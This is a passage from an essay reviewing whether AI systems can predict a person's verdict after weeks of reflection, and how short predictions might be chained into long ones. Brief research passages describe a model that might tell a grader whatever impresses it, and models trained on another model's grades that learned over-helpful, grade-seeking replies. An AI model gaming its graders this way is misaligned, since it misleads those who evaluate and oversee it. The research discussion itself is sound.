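The bookshelf example shows that a result can depend on order and still have a shortcut. In that example, the whole stack of cards is available at the start, but the researcher's later steps depend on her earlier findings. If those steps also affect her verdict, a predictor can't divide up the work in the same way.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral reflection converges. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories support the same principles, and compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. He also expected people to reach similar views about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, carefully considered the same arguments and avoided distorting influences. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), argued that the idea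 of a reason for acting assumes that fully rational people would converge in what they want.

Over several centuries, many societies gave up slavery and moved towards liberal values. Michael Huemer takes this as evidence that people have been discovering moral truths. However, those societies traded with each other, conquered each other and read each other's books, so they did not change independently.

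Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly consistent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose main aim is to make other people suffer. Sharon Street argues that such a person may be making no mistake of fact or logic, so further reflection need not change his mind. If she is right, people who start with different values may never agree, and humanity's long reflection might have no single conclusion to predict. Such disagreement is much less of an obstacle to predicting one person's conclusion, because a predictor that knew Caligula's starting values could probably forecast his quite easily.

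It is a bigger problem if the same person could reach different conclusions by thinking in a different order. In 1994, David Sobel raised a related problem for the theory that what is good for someone is whatever they would want if they knew what every possible life was like. To know this, they would have to experience the lives one after another, and each could change how they reacted to the next. Erasing their memory between lives would only postpone the problem until the memories came back.

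Joe Carlsmith's essay "On the limits of idealized values" (2021) raises the same difficulty for reflection. There may be many reasonable ways to set up a person's reflection, each leading to a different conclusion, with nothing to show which is right. In 2025, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, one of the philosophers who proposed the long reflection, argued that widespread convergence on the correct moral view is unlikely.

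In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found evidence that the order in which people see moral puzzles affects even professional philosophers. It changed both their judgments about the cases and the general principles they endorsed afterwards. In 2015, they found that order still mattered when they asked participants to reflect carefully before answering. The participants thought for minutes, not weeks, so the effect might disappear with more time. It could also grow if someone adopted a principle on the first day and judged everything else by it.

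The water authority could test for this problem by having a model write the researcher's notebook twenty times, with the studies in a different order each time. If all twenty notebooks ended in "no", the order would probably matter little, and a direct prediction might be good enough for similar questions. If eleven ended in "no" and nine in "yes", the authority would know not to rely on a one-word answer. The test would work only if the model responded to the order of the studies as the researcher would.

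## How well can present systems predict people's considered judgments?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a machine can predict the researcher's verdict. Such a test would require giving many people two weeks each on hard questions, collecting the machine's predictions on the first day, and comparing them with the people's answers on the fourteenth. The existing studies cover thinking that lasts from a few seconds to three days, and many test only predictions of how a group will divide, not of what one person will say.

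### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng offered the rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) wanted to predict slower judgments, which are hard to collect in large numbers. If it takes five hours to find the errors in a lecture, collecting a million such checks is impractical. The researchers proposed collecting a few slow judgments and many quick ones, and training programs on both to predict the slow ones. They were also motivated by safety, since act-based agents would need such predictions.

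In two tasks, volunteers gave the probability that a statement was true. In the first, they judged estimation questions, such as whether "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg", without looking anything up. In the second, they judged claims by American politicians and could search the web. On the estimation questions, people answered within 15 seconds, then had another 60 seconds to revise, then another 180. For the political claims, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, so the slowest judgments took eight minutes at most, and people could stop earlier. The researchers collected more than 25,000 judgments from over 800 people.

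The researchers scored each program by its mean squared error, so a program that predicted 70% when the person wrote 90% had an error of 0.2² = 0.04 on that question. Always predicting 50% gave an average error of 0.138 on the estimation questions and 0.137 on the political claims. One of the best programs had errors of 0.098 and 0.123. When the researchers hid about 97% of the slow judgments during training, that program's errors rose to 0.114 and 0.127, so quick judgments could replace many of the slow ones, at least on the estimation questions.

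However, this program pooled everyone's answers to a question and did not use the question's content or the identity of the person answering. It worked much like the statistician who counts the researcher's past verdicts, and it could not predict answers to a question that nobody had answered yet.

The study also shows how far people's answers can be from the truth. Evans and colleagues calculated that a program given every correct answer, which predicted that people would give that answer with full confidence, would have errors of 0.216 and 0.242, much worse than always predicting 50%. A program also given people's usual level of confidence would have errors of 0.111 and 0.112. On the political claims, that was better than every program without access to the correct answers.

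Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were unlikely to make a good test. The slow judgments were too similar to the quick ones. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, so the team could not separate differences between people from noise. There were fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for the programs of the time to learn much from the wording. The team recommended tasks that need more research and allow richer answers, and suggested recording the steps people take. They had tried a task closer to the toxicologist's work, which asked researchers to judge how useful a paper was to them, but too few people took part.

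### Predicting how a group will answer

Language models removed one of these obstacles, because they can interpret questions that nobody has answered before. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 models on 20 collections of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and gambles. Each model predicted what percentage of a group chose each option.

A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than assuming that people choose every option equally often. If 80% of toxicologists would reject the chemical, predicting an even split would miss by 30 percentage points. A model that predicted 62% would miss by 18 points, which is 40% less, so it would score about 40. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero.

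Scores varied widely around the average. Claude scored 67 on questions from American opinion surveys and 71 on one set of moral dilemmas, but −38 on another. Extra training to follow instructions improved models' predictions on questions where people mostly agreed and worsened them where people were most divided. Models also did worse when predicting the answers of a particular group, such as people of a certain religion or age, although Hu and colleagues had chosen questions on which such groups differ.

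Far more capable models have appeared since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in early 2025, but they may not be much better at predicting people's answers. Although larger models generally did better on SimBench, *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) found no significant advantage for expensive flagship models over cheaper ones in reproducing the results of human studies. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested Chiron, a model trained specifically on human behaviour, on 15 social science studies that it had not seen. Chiron's error in predicting the spread of answers was 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for the general-purpose models, and the stronger general-purpose models did worse than a weaker one.

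The way researchers question the models may explain part of this disagreement. In SimBench, a model mostly states percentages, while in the Chiron tests it plays thousands of participants one at a time. If it always gives the most likely answer, the simulated participants will all agree. In one of the Chiron studies, three leading models gave every simulated participant in the same condition the same answer.

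Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, found a similar lack of variety with OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. They gave it profiles of 640 imaginary Koreans and asked about environmental and family policy. Two real people of the same sex, education, region and age group chose the same pair of options 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for two simulated ones. If the water authority had a model write the researcher's notebook twenty times and every copy ended in "no", the agreement might reflect the model's lack of variety rather than the researcher's certainty.

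### Predicting one person

A prediction that is accurate for toxicologists in general may be wrong for a particular toxicologist. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions of 54 individuals' views on healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules about what people may build where). Each person filled in a questionnaire and answered 8 to 20 questions from a chatbot.

In the first task, a model used the interview to predict how the person saw a particular consideration, such as whether more accurate technology would make them favour cameras. The best system got 77.6% right, compared with 65.8% for always giving the most common answer. In the second task, the model predicted how the person's opinion would respond to a new condition, such as checking the footage only after a problem and keeping it for just two days. The best model got 68.6% right, compared with 58.2%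 for the most common answer. The scoring was lenient, since a prediction two points off on a ten-point scale still counted as correct.

Thirteen of the participants answered again 14 days later and matched their earlier answers about 85% of the time on both tasks. They did not spend those two weeks deliberating, so the retest does not measure the effects of long reflection. But it suggests that even an excellent predictor of the researcher would sometimes be wrong, because her answers would not always stay the same.

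The models' most common failure was to assume that a person's opinion had stayed the same when it had changed. On healthcare, OpenAI's GPT-4o was only 49% accurate at telling whether an opinion had changed, but 89% accurate at telling the direction of the change. This is a serious weakness in a predictor of deliberation, because the researcher's two weeks matter most when she drops her first opinion.

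On the second task, GPT-4o was right 63.1% of the time when given a person's own interview on the topic, 44.6% when given the same person's interview on a different topic, and 39.3% when given somebody else's interview. The water authority should therefore give the machine the researcher's past work on chemicals, and expect little help from her views on zoning.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) cites a more encouraging result from 2024. Joon Sung Park and colleagues used interviews to build simulations of about 1,000 people, which reproduced those people's answers almost as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The 2026 study attempted the harder task of simulating how beliefs develop, and did so with less information. It used demographic and personality data to simulate 341 people from an earlier multi-stage experiment on political beliefs, and the simulated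 beliefs developed in systematically different ways from the real ones. Like HugAgent, the two results suggest that it is easier to predict what someone thinks now than what would change their mind.

### Does it help to think before answering?

Several studies have compared models that reason in writing before they predict with models that answer at once.

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small model to predict the next line in everyday conversations. They trained some versions using another language model's grades for how closely each predicted line matched the real one, and others to give the real line a higher probability. They tried both methods with and without written thoughts.

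In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) predicted what particular people wrote in news comments, book reviews, emails and other texts. A language model graded each prediction from 0 to 100 on how well it captured the main points of the real text.

Higher numbers are better in every row of this table. The log-probabilities are negative, so −1.24 is better than −1.72.

| Test | Model or training | Little or no thinking | More thinking |
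|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.80 | 39.46 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 32.89 | 33.16 |
| | o4-mini | 27.77 | 28.99 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-8b, no extra training | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| | trained to copy real replies | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| | trained on a model's grades | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Gandhi and colleagues (log-probability of the real line) | trained on a model's grades | −4.4 | −10.2 |
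| | trained on the real lines | −1.72 | −1.24 |

Reasoning before answering made hardly any difference on SimBench. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports the same for GPT-5, which scored 60.02 with minimal reasoning and 59.07 with more. Hu and colleagues suspect that written reasoning makes a model too rational to predict people who answer by rules of thumb. If so, these results are weak evidence about the toxicologist, because most survey respondents did not reason for long and there was little reasoning for the model to reproduce.

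Gandhi and colleagues found that the effect of thinking depends on what the training rewards. Models trained to get high grades from another model learned to write long, over-helpful replies. Thinking raised their grades but made them worse at predicting people. Thinking helped when training rewarded only thoughts that made the person's actual words more probable. In one conversation where a child is ill, the model trained to think has the mother say she will call the doctor and stay at home, while the version without thoughts has her tell the child, "Maybe you should go to the doctor".

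Human judges then compared predicted lines with real ones and chose the more natural. They preferred the predictions of the model that thought 49.75% of the time, and those of the model that did not 47.25% of the time. With only 100 conversations, that gap could easily be due to chance, so the probabilities are better evidence. A reply can also sound natural without being the one this person would give.

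HUMANLM is the clearest test of whether it helps to model the states that lead to a person's answer. Wu and colleagues trained a model to describe the person's beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance and way of communicating before writing the reply. It scored 13.2, while a similar model with ordinary thinking scored 10.4, so the content of the thinking seems to have mattered more than whether the model did any.

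Gandhi and colleagues' findings make a language model's grades weak evidence, but Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to write a reply to a Reddit post and compare it with three predictions. HUMANLM's prediction was judged most similar by 41.4% of them, while 30.6% chose the one from the untrained model with thinking and 27.9% chose the one from the model trained on grades with ordinary thinking. Training on grades alone had therefore raised the grades without making the replies any closer to what people wrote. Even HUMANLM's advantage does not show that it had identified what people felt or believed, because the researchers inferred those states from the replies and never asked the people who wrote them.

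### Predicting how discussion changes opinions

The toxicologist would hear other people's arguments during the two weeks, and several studies have tested how well models predict the effect of such arguments. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people gave their opinion on a topic such as universal basic income, read three messages from other participants, and gave their opinion again. Language models given matching profiles and put through the same procedure struggled to simulate how the participants' opinions changed.

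*DEBATE* (2025) covers discussions among 2,788 people in groups of four. Simulated groups agreed faster and more completely than real ones, though training models on human discussions reduced this difference. Predictions were also worse when a model continued from its own simulated discussion instead of the real one, which matters for any attempt to join many short predictions into a long one.

The longest deliberation in this research was a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea, where a panel of citizens considered whether the country should finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey people, give them information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. Of those who took a side, 57.0% initially wanted to resume construction, compared with 59.3% after presentations and study materials and 59.2% after a three-day session.

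Jang and colleagues tried to reproduce this with six language models, including GPT-6-sol. For each model they created 498 simulated citizens from real survey records of people's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six.

Before reading anything, between 29% and 89% of the simulated citizens favoured resuming, depending on the model. After the debates the range was 31% to 49%, so all six models predicted a majority for stopping, but the real panel chose to resume. The models' errors averaged about 16 percentage points just before the debates and about 18 after them, so simulating the discussion did not improve the prediction. The results were similar when each simulated citizen wrote alone, without seeing the others' arguments.

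All the models could name the panel's real decision when asked directly. To check whether this knowledge had affected the simulation, the researchers repeated it with a fictional plant name. The new results were at most two points closer to the real ones.

This test was hard in some ways. The simulated debates lasted three rounds and had no expert presentations or moderators, the researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, and the profiles contained far less about each person than the water authority would know about its researcher. But the test was very easy in another way, because a forecaster who had seen the second survey and predicted no change would have been wrong by only 0.1 points.

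But people can change their minds even when the total stays stable. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examined three other deliberative polls and found that participants changed places relative to one another instead of all moving together. The Korean organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether a model correctly predicted which participants changed their minds.

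*DeliberationBench* (2026) shows another way averages can mislead. It compared changes in the views of 4,088 Americans who talked to language models about policy with changes in earlier deliberative polls. The average changes were similar, but people's opinions spread further apart after talking to a model and moved closer together in the polls. Although the study measured how models influence people, not how well they predict them, it suggests that the authority could not safely assume the researcher would reach the same conclusions if she talked to a model instead of her colleagues.

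### From three days to two weeks

The longest deliberation that any of these studies tried to predict was the three-day session in Korea, and the researchers could check their predictions only against the group's totals. Tests on individuals cover far less thinking. Participants in Wu and colleagues' live test spent an average of 32 minutes on the whole task, including writing about themselves and rating the predictions. The slow judgments of 2018 took at most eight minutes. The toxicologist's 80 hours of work would be 150 times as long as the 32-minute average and 600 times as long as the eight-minute maximum.

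The short tests also don't show whether a person's reflection would converge, so we can't tell from them whether predictions would become more or less accurate as people reflected for longer. Testing this would require following the same people on the same questions and trying to predict their answers after an hour, a day and two weeks.

Many records of slow human judgment already exist, such as court verdicts and reviews of academic papers. Evans and colleagues noted that these records usually omit the same person's quick judgment and the time spent on the slow one. A paper review, for example, may have taken ten minutes or two hours. Someone would therefore have to collect new data. If 100 people worked for two weeks each, their 8,000 hours would cost $144,000 at the rate of about $18 an hour that Wu and colleagues paid. Toxicologists would charge more, but a large AI company could easily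 afford that.

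## Can many short predictions be joined into one long one?

If 100 toxicologists worked for two weeks each, the water authority would have only 100 verdicts to train a predictor on, but it would have records of 480,000 minutes of work, a reasonable amount of data for learning what toxicologists do in a minute. A minute of work is also easier to predict than a verdict. A toxicologist will probably finish the paragraph she is reading or look up the table it mentions, and someone can check a minute later whether she did.

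Chaining means predicting a short stretch of thought, feeding the result back in, and repeating until the predictions cover the whole two weeks. It might also be safer, because Taylor's doubts about very short horizons leave open the possibility that a machine could predict each minute without pursuing goals. If so, a long series of such predictions might reach the verdict without involving any goals except the researcher's own.

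### Ways to divide up the thinking

The simplest arrangement is a chain of predictions linked by written notes. The machine starts with the authority's question and an empty notebook, and predicts what the researcher would write in her first hour. For the second hour, it receives only the question and those notes, and predicts what she would add or cross out. Each later round works the same way from the updated notebook, and the last entry after 80 rounds is her predicted verdict.

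This leaves open whom the machine is predicting. The real researcher remembers the previous day's work, so her notes can omit some of what she knows, and a machine that predicts her from the notes must guess the rest. The designers could instead train it on people who spend an hour with a stranger's notebook and then leave. That data is easy to collect, but the machine would then be predicting a series of strangers, each working from the last one's notes, when the authority wanted one person's considered view.

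Christiano's HCH replaces the chain with a tree. A person receives a question and has, say, an hour to answer it. She can send sub-questions to copies of herself, who each have an hour and can send sub-questions of their own. The researcher at the top might ask whether the second study used clean samples, and the copy who gets this question might ask another how contamination would affect the readings. In the ideal version, the tree can go on indefinitely. If each person sends nine questions and the tree stops after two levels of helpers, 1 + 9 + 81 = 91 people work for an hour each. Their total is more than the researcher's 80 hours, but a finding at the bottom passes through only two other people before it reaches the authority.

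Iterated amplification is Christiano's proposal for training a machine to approximate such a tree. Designers first train a model to predict the answers a person would give after working alone for an hour. Then they let the person consult this model while she works on harder questions, and train a second model to predict the answers she gives with its help. She consults the second model in the next round, and so on. Each model has to predict only an hour of a person's work, but after ten rounds the answers approximate those of a tree ten levels deep. The person can check the model's answers, knowing that it is imperfect, but she will miss some errors and the next model will learn to reproduce them.

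Even a perfect HCH tree would not necessarily reach the conclusion the researcher would reach after two weeks, because dozens of people who each see a fragment of the problem may settle on something else. Supporters of HCH hope for an answer at least as good as hers. The authority might prefer such an answer, but predicting it is a different task from predicting her conclusion.

In a comment on a post by John Wentworth, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested repeating a single day. The simulated researcher wakes up at the same time on the same date each time, with a written record of all her previous work but no memory of it. The machine predicts her day, adds the new pages to the record and starts the day again. Ten repetitions produce ten days of work without the date changing. More realistically, according to Kosoy, the starting time would move forward with the real date. The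 machine could also occasionally consult the real researcher to check that its predictions were still accurate.

Kosoy's main aim was to keep future AI systems out of the prediction, but the loop also makes very long reflection easier to describe. A century of work takes 36,500 repetitions of the same day, and the machine never has to predict the world a hundred years from now. But if the laboratory needs three days to send its raw data, the researcher will never receive them, because the day starts again before they arrive.

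*Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026), a proposal from Redwood Research, joins short predictions by having a model predict its own next forecast, without writing out anyone's thoughts. For an election on 7 November, the model predicts on 7 August what it will forecast on 7 September. The September forecast is in turn a prediction of what it will forecast on 7 October, when it predicts the winner. The model is rewarded for how closely each of the first two forecasts matches the next one, and for how closely the last matches the actual result.

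The water authority could do the same with daily forecasts of the researcher's verdict. If the model gives "no" a 70% chance on Monday and an 80% chance on Tuesday, training moves its Monday forecast part of the way towards 80%. This closely resembles temporal difference learning, an established training method that uses later estimates as targets for earlier ones. The update is V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)], where V(s) is today's forecast, V(s′) is tomorrow's, and α sets the size of the correction. With α = 0.1, Monday's 70% becomes 71%.

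Arun's proposal is meant for a model that can make good long forecasts but optimizes only for rewards it will receive soon. If asked directly about an event three months away, such a model might give whatever answer would impress a grader today. A chain of short forecasts gives it a reason to make each one accurate. If it could predict a mistake in its next forecast, it would have the same reason to avoid that mistake when making that forecast, so in theory its best strategy throughout is to forecast the real result.

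The method needs a real result to check the forecasts against. Without one, the forecasts could agree with one another and still bear no relation to what the researcher would write. She therefore has to do the two weeks of work, and the authority must keep the forecasts from her in case they influence what she writes. Recursive forecasting could train a predictor on questions that people eventually answer, but it cannot check a forecast of humanity's long reflection.

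### How small errors add up

Ten eight-hour days contain 4,800 minutes. Suppose a machine predicts each minute correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it predicts all 4,800 minutes correctly is 0.999⁴⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.8%. On average, it would make nearly five errors.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the longest chain of steps that a machine can complete with probability s of making no errors. If its accuracy on each step is p, the length is ln(s)/ln(p). The table uses s = 50%.

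| Accuracy per minute | Length with an even chance of no error | Chance of no error in 4,800 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 minutes | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 11.5 hours | 0.8% |
| 99.99% | 115.5 hours | 62% |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the chain ten times as long, even though the gain looks minor on a test of single minutes. An even chance of getting through all 4,800 minutes requires an error rate of no more than about one in 6,900 steps.

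Using longer steps doesn't change the requirement much. If the machine predicted an hour at a time, it would need 80 steps and could make only about one error in every 116. That is one error in about 6,960 minutes, the same rate as with one-minute steps. Short steps help only if a machine makes fewer errors per hour when it predicts a minute at a time.

An error is also hard to define. The machine will never predict the researcher's exact words for two weeks, and she might not write the same sentence herself if she could live the same minute twice. An error should therefore mean a step that she would not plausibly have taken. Nobody seems to have measured this kind of accuracy for minute-long steps, so 99.9% is only an illustration.

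The 0.8% figure holds only if a single error ruins the prediction, so it is too pessimistic if the researcher tends to catch mistakes. The simulated researcher might copy a number wrongly on Tuesday and notice on Thursday, just as the real one would notice her own mistake. If nine in ten errors were corrected before they affected the verdict, the chance of a good result would rise from 0.8% to about 62%.

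Some errors may also stop mattering without anyone noticing them. If the evidence strongly favours "no", an error in the first week may waste a few hours but leave the verdict unchanged. If only errors in the last two days matter, 960 steps have to be predicted correctly, and the chance of that is about 38%. But if the researcher's early reading determines everything she reads later, as in the comparison with Pólya's urn, early errors matter most.

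Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones of the same size. Suppose each predicted minute adds an error of a hundredth of a percentage point to the researcher's confidence in "yes". If the errors are randomly upward or downward, they largely cancel, and the total after 4,800 minutes is typically about 0.7 points. If every error is upward, the total is 48 points. Someone checking individual minutes would almost certainly miss an error of a hundredth of a point, so being able to check each step easily is less reassuring than it seems.

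Recursive forecasting has a similar weakness. If a model can't predict the result, the resulting error is added only once, however many forecasts are in the chain. But if it tends to give optimistic answers, and predicts that its later forecasts will be optimistic too, it may add a little optimism every time. Arun calculates that with a penalty equal to the square of the forecasting error, the bias grows in proportion to the number of links, so one extra point a day becomes ten points over ten forecasts. With a logarithmic penalty, the bias can grow exponentially. Training should reduce the bias, because each biased forecast visibly fails to match the next one.

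A common way to remove random errors is to predict each step several times and take a vote. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) ask a model repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same answer, the winner is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). For p = 99.9% and a lead of two votes, about one step in a million goes wrong. The chance of an error-free chain of 4,800 steps would rise from 0.8% to 99.5%.

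That works only if the errors are independent. Suppose the model wrongly predicts, 60% of the time, that the researcher will trust a famous laboratory at one point in her work. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the wrong answer will win 77% of the time, and more votes would make it win even more often.

Voting also distorts the prediction when the researcher could go either way. If there is a 60% chance that she opens the first study before the second, a vote raises the predicted chance to 77%. Over thousands of steps, this could make 20 predicted notebooks agree when the notebooks from 20 real fortnights would differ. Voting suits problems with one right answer at each step, but much of what a person does in a day has no single right answer.

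### When one mistake leads to another

In imitation learning, a machine learns to copy an expert from recordings of the expert at work. Research in this field gives a reason to expect worse results than the simple arithmetic suggests, because a mistake changes the situation the machine faces next. If the predicted researcher writes 0.3 where the real one would have written 3.0, the next prediction starts from a page that the real researcher would not have produced, and the recordings don't show how she would continue from it.

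In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved an upper bound on mistakes that grows with the square of the number of steps. If a machine trained to imitate an expert errs at a rate ε in situations from the expert's own work, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps of its own. For 4,800 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, T²ε is 23,040, which is more than the number of steps, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee an average of no more than one mistake, the error rate would have to be below about one in 23 million.

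This is a worst case, though some problems do behave this badly. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a method called DAgger that can do much better. The machine acts on its own for a while. The expert then says what she would have done in each situation it reached, including the ones it reached by mistake, and the designers retrain it on all the examples so far. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

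With enough rounds of this, the extra time lost grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most time one mistake can waste if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the researcher could recover from any mistake within an hour, u would be 60 minutes, and errors would waste about 60 × 4,800 × 0.001 = 288 minutes, or 6% of her time. But if a mistake could set her on the wrong path for good, u could be as long as the rest of the fortnight, and the advantage over the older method would disappear.

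Kosoy suggests consulting the real researcher from time to time, which would serve much the same purpose. The authority could show her pages from the predicted notebook and ask what she would do next. Early in the chain, this would take her a few minutes. By the ninth day, she would have to absorb eight days of notes before she could give a useful answer, so the check could take most of a morning.

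Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, are more optimistic about copying from recordings alone. They studied machines that learn by giving a high probability to whatever the expert did next, which is also how language models learn from text. They proved that if the expert applies the same rule at every step, without randomness, and the machine can represent that rule, the expected loss grows no faster than R log|Π|/n. R is the largest total score available, |Π| is the number of rules the machine could learn, and n is the number of recordings.

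If each step earns its own point, R and the loss both grow in proportion to the length of the task, not to its square. If the score depends only on whether the final verdict is right, R is the same for tasks of any length, so the loss doesn't depend on length. A longer task gives a machine more chances to go wrong, but a longer recording also makes a wrong rule more likely to be exposed in training, and the two effects can cancel. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, machines that copied the expert did no worse on longer tasks.

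In this guarantee, n counts recordings of the whole task from beginning to end, so the authority's 480,000 minutes count as 100 recordings. The guarantee therefore requires the two-week data that chaining was supposed to make unnecessary. The researcher is also unlikely to behave like a fixed rule. For experts who act partly at random, Foster and colleagues found that growth with the square of the length can be unavoidable when every step counts, although growth becomes proportional to length again under a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes.

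### Long chains that models have completed

Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models could carry out a long task when they already had the plan and all the information. They gave each model a list of common words, each with a number. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, almost always got the first addition right, but fewer than half its runs were still error-free after 15 turns.

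The models became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier totals in the record with correct or wrong ones. The models, including very large ones, made more mistakes on turn 100 when the record contained more wrong totals. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason in writing before each answer didn't have this problem. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training directed the models towards correct answers instead of likely continuations of the text. They also found that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

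Neither remedy works well for predicting a particular person. If a researcher's notebook contains several careless mistakes, she is probably careless, and a good predictor should expect more of them. But if the predictor introduced those mistakes, it will wrongly take them as evidence that she is careless. A predictor trained to get the right answer would avoid this, but it would also correct mistakes that she would have made. The notebook doesn't show which mistakes are hers and which are the predictor's.

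In another version of the test, the models received many words at once and had to give only the final total. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Large models that answered without written reasoning, such as DeepSeek-V3, failed beyond six additions. Majority voting improved these results only slightly. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably get further.

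Meyerson and colleagues went much further with a small model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model covered a single move. It received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The team repeated the call for each move until one answer led by three votes, and used that answer.

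The system completed every move correctly. Without voting, at one error per thousand moves, the chance of this would have been less than 1 in 10^400. Voting worked because the model rarely made the same mistake twice. When the researchers ran it twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got none of them wrong both times. They also threw away answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, since these tended to come from runs in which the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Even so, one move needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

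This is impressive evidence that a very long chain of predictions need not fail, but the task is very different from the researcher's. Even after half a million moves, the positions of the 20 disks contain everything that matters about the earlier ones. Every position has one correct next move under the strategy, so the program can choose between answers by counting identical ones. Two predictions of the researcher's next minute will rarely match word for word, so another model would have to judge whether they meant the same thing. The team also supplied the strategy in advance. They distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight that produces one, and leave extending the method to insights for future work. In early experiments, a version that also decided how to split up the problem gave promising results on multiplying large numbers.

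Models also complete long tasks when nobody gives them a plan. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures models' time horizons on tasks where they may reason in writing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 214 minutes for GPT-5 and three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

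Sixteen hours is a fifth of the researcher's 80. A language model gets that far by taking many short steps, each building on what it has already written or found out, so chains of short steps can clearly accomplish a lot of work. However, developers train these systems to succeed by whatever route works. A model can run a faulty program it has written, see it fail and try again, but it can't run the researcher to check whether its prediction of her has gone wrong. It also shouldn't correct every mistake in her reasoning, because an accurate prediction includes the mistakes she would make.

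### What the notes leave out

Even perfect predictions could lead to the wrong verdict if splitting the reflection into short stretches changed how the person thinks. *my ai predictions for 2027* illustrates the problem with someone who forgets everything every ten seconds and has only the words they have written so far. They would no longer know which approaches had seemed promising and which had led nowhere, unless they had written it down. Hour-long stretches would be much better, but the person would still lose whatever they hadn't written down at the end of each one.

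Suppose that on the third day the researcher notices that the odd readings all came from one batch of bottles. It doesn't seem important, so she doesn't write it down. On the eighth day the laboratory emails her about a problem with its bottles. The real researcher remembers the batch and writes "no". A researcher who has only her notes would see nothing of interest in the email and carry on. She could try to write down everything she notices, but then she would spend most of each day reading her notes.

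People have run into this difficulty in a game where each player works on a hard mathematical or programming problem for ten minutes, then passes a shared document to the next player. The groups found the problems hard, but the organisers couldn't tell whether this was due to the problems, the teams or the software. One player sometimes needed the full ten minutes just to read what the others had tried. That player made the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

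Some of what a person learns may be impossible to write down in a useful form. For example, after a week with the data, a toxicologist may glance at a graph and sense that something is wrong with it. People have debated online whether a group who had never seen linear algebra could invent it in one-hour shifts, connected only by notes. One side thinks they would certainly fail, because nobody can get used to so many new and interlocking ideas in an hour, however good the notes are. The other side thinks competent adults might manage it with obsessive note-taking and steadily better methods for using the notes. Nobody has tried it for long enough to find out.

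Training on minutes of work from every stage of real projects would reduce the problem. A machine might then learn what people tend to do on the ninth day with a given set of notes, including what they tend to know but haven't written down. But it can only guess what this particular researcher noticed on the third day. Collecting the training data also requires employing people for the full two weeks, so cheap data are again not enough.

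HCH has a related difficulty, because the person at the top must know which questions to ask. If one copy reads about the bottles and another reads the laboratory's email, neither has a reason to connect the two. The first would have to mention the bottles while answering a question about something else, and the person who received both answers would have to see the link within her hour. A tree can read a lot very quickly, as with the ten assistants who each took one study, but it may be worse than one person at noticing things nobody asked about.

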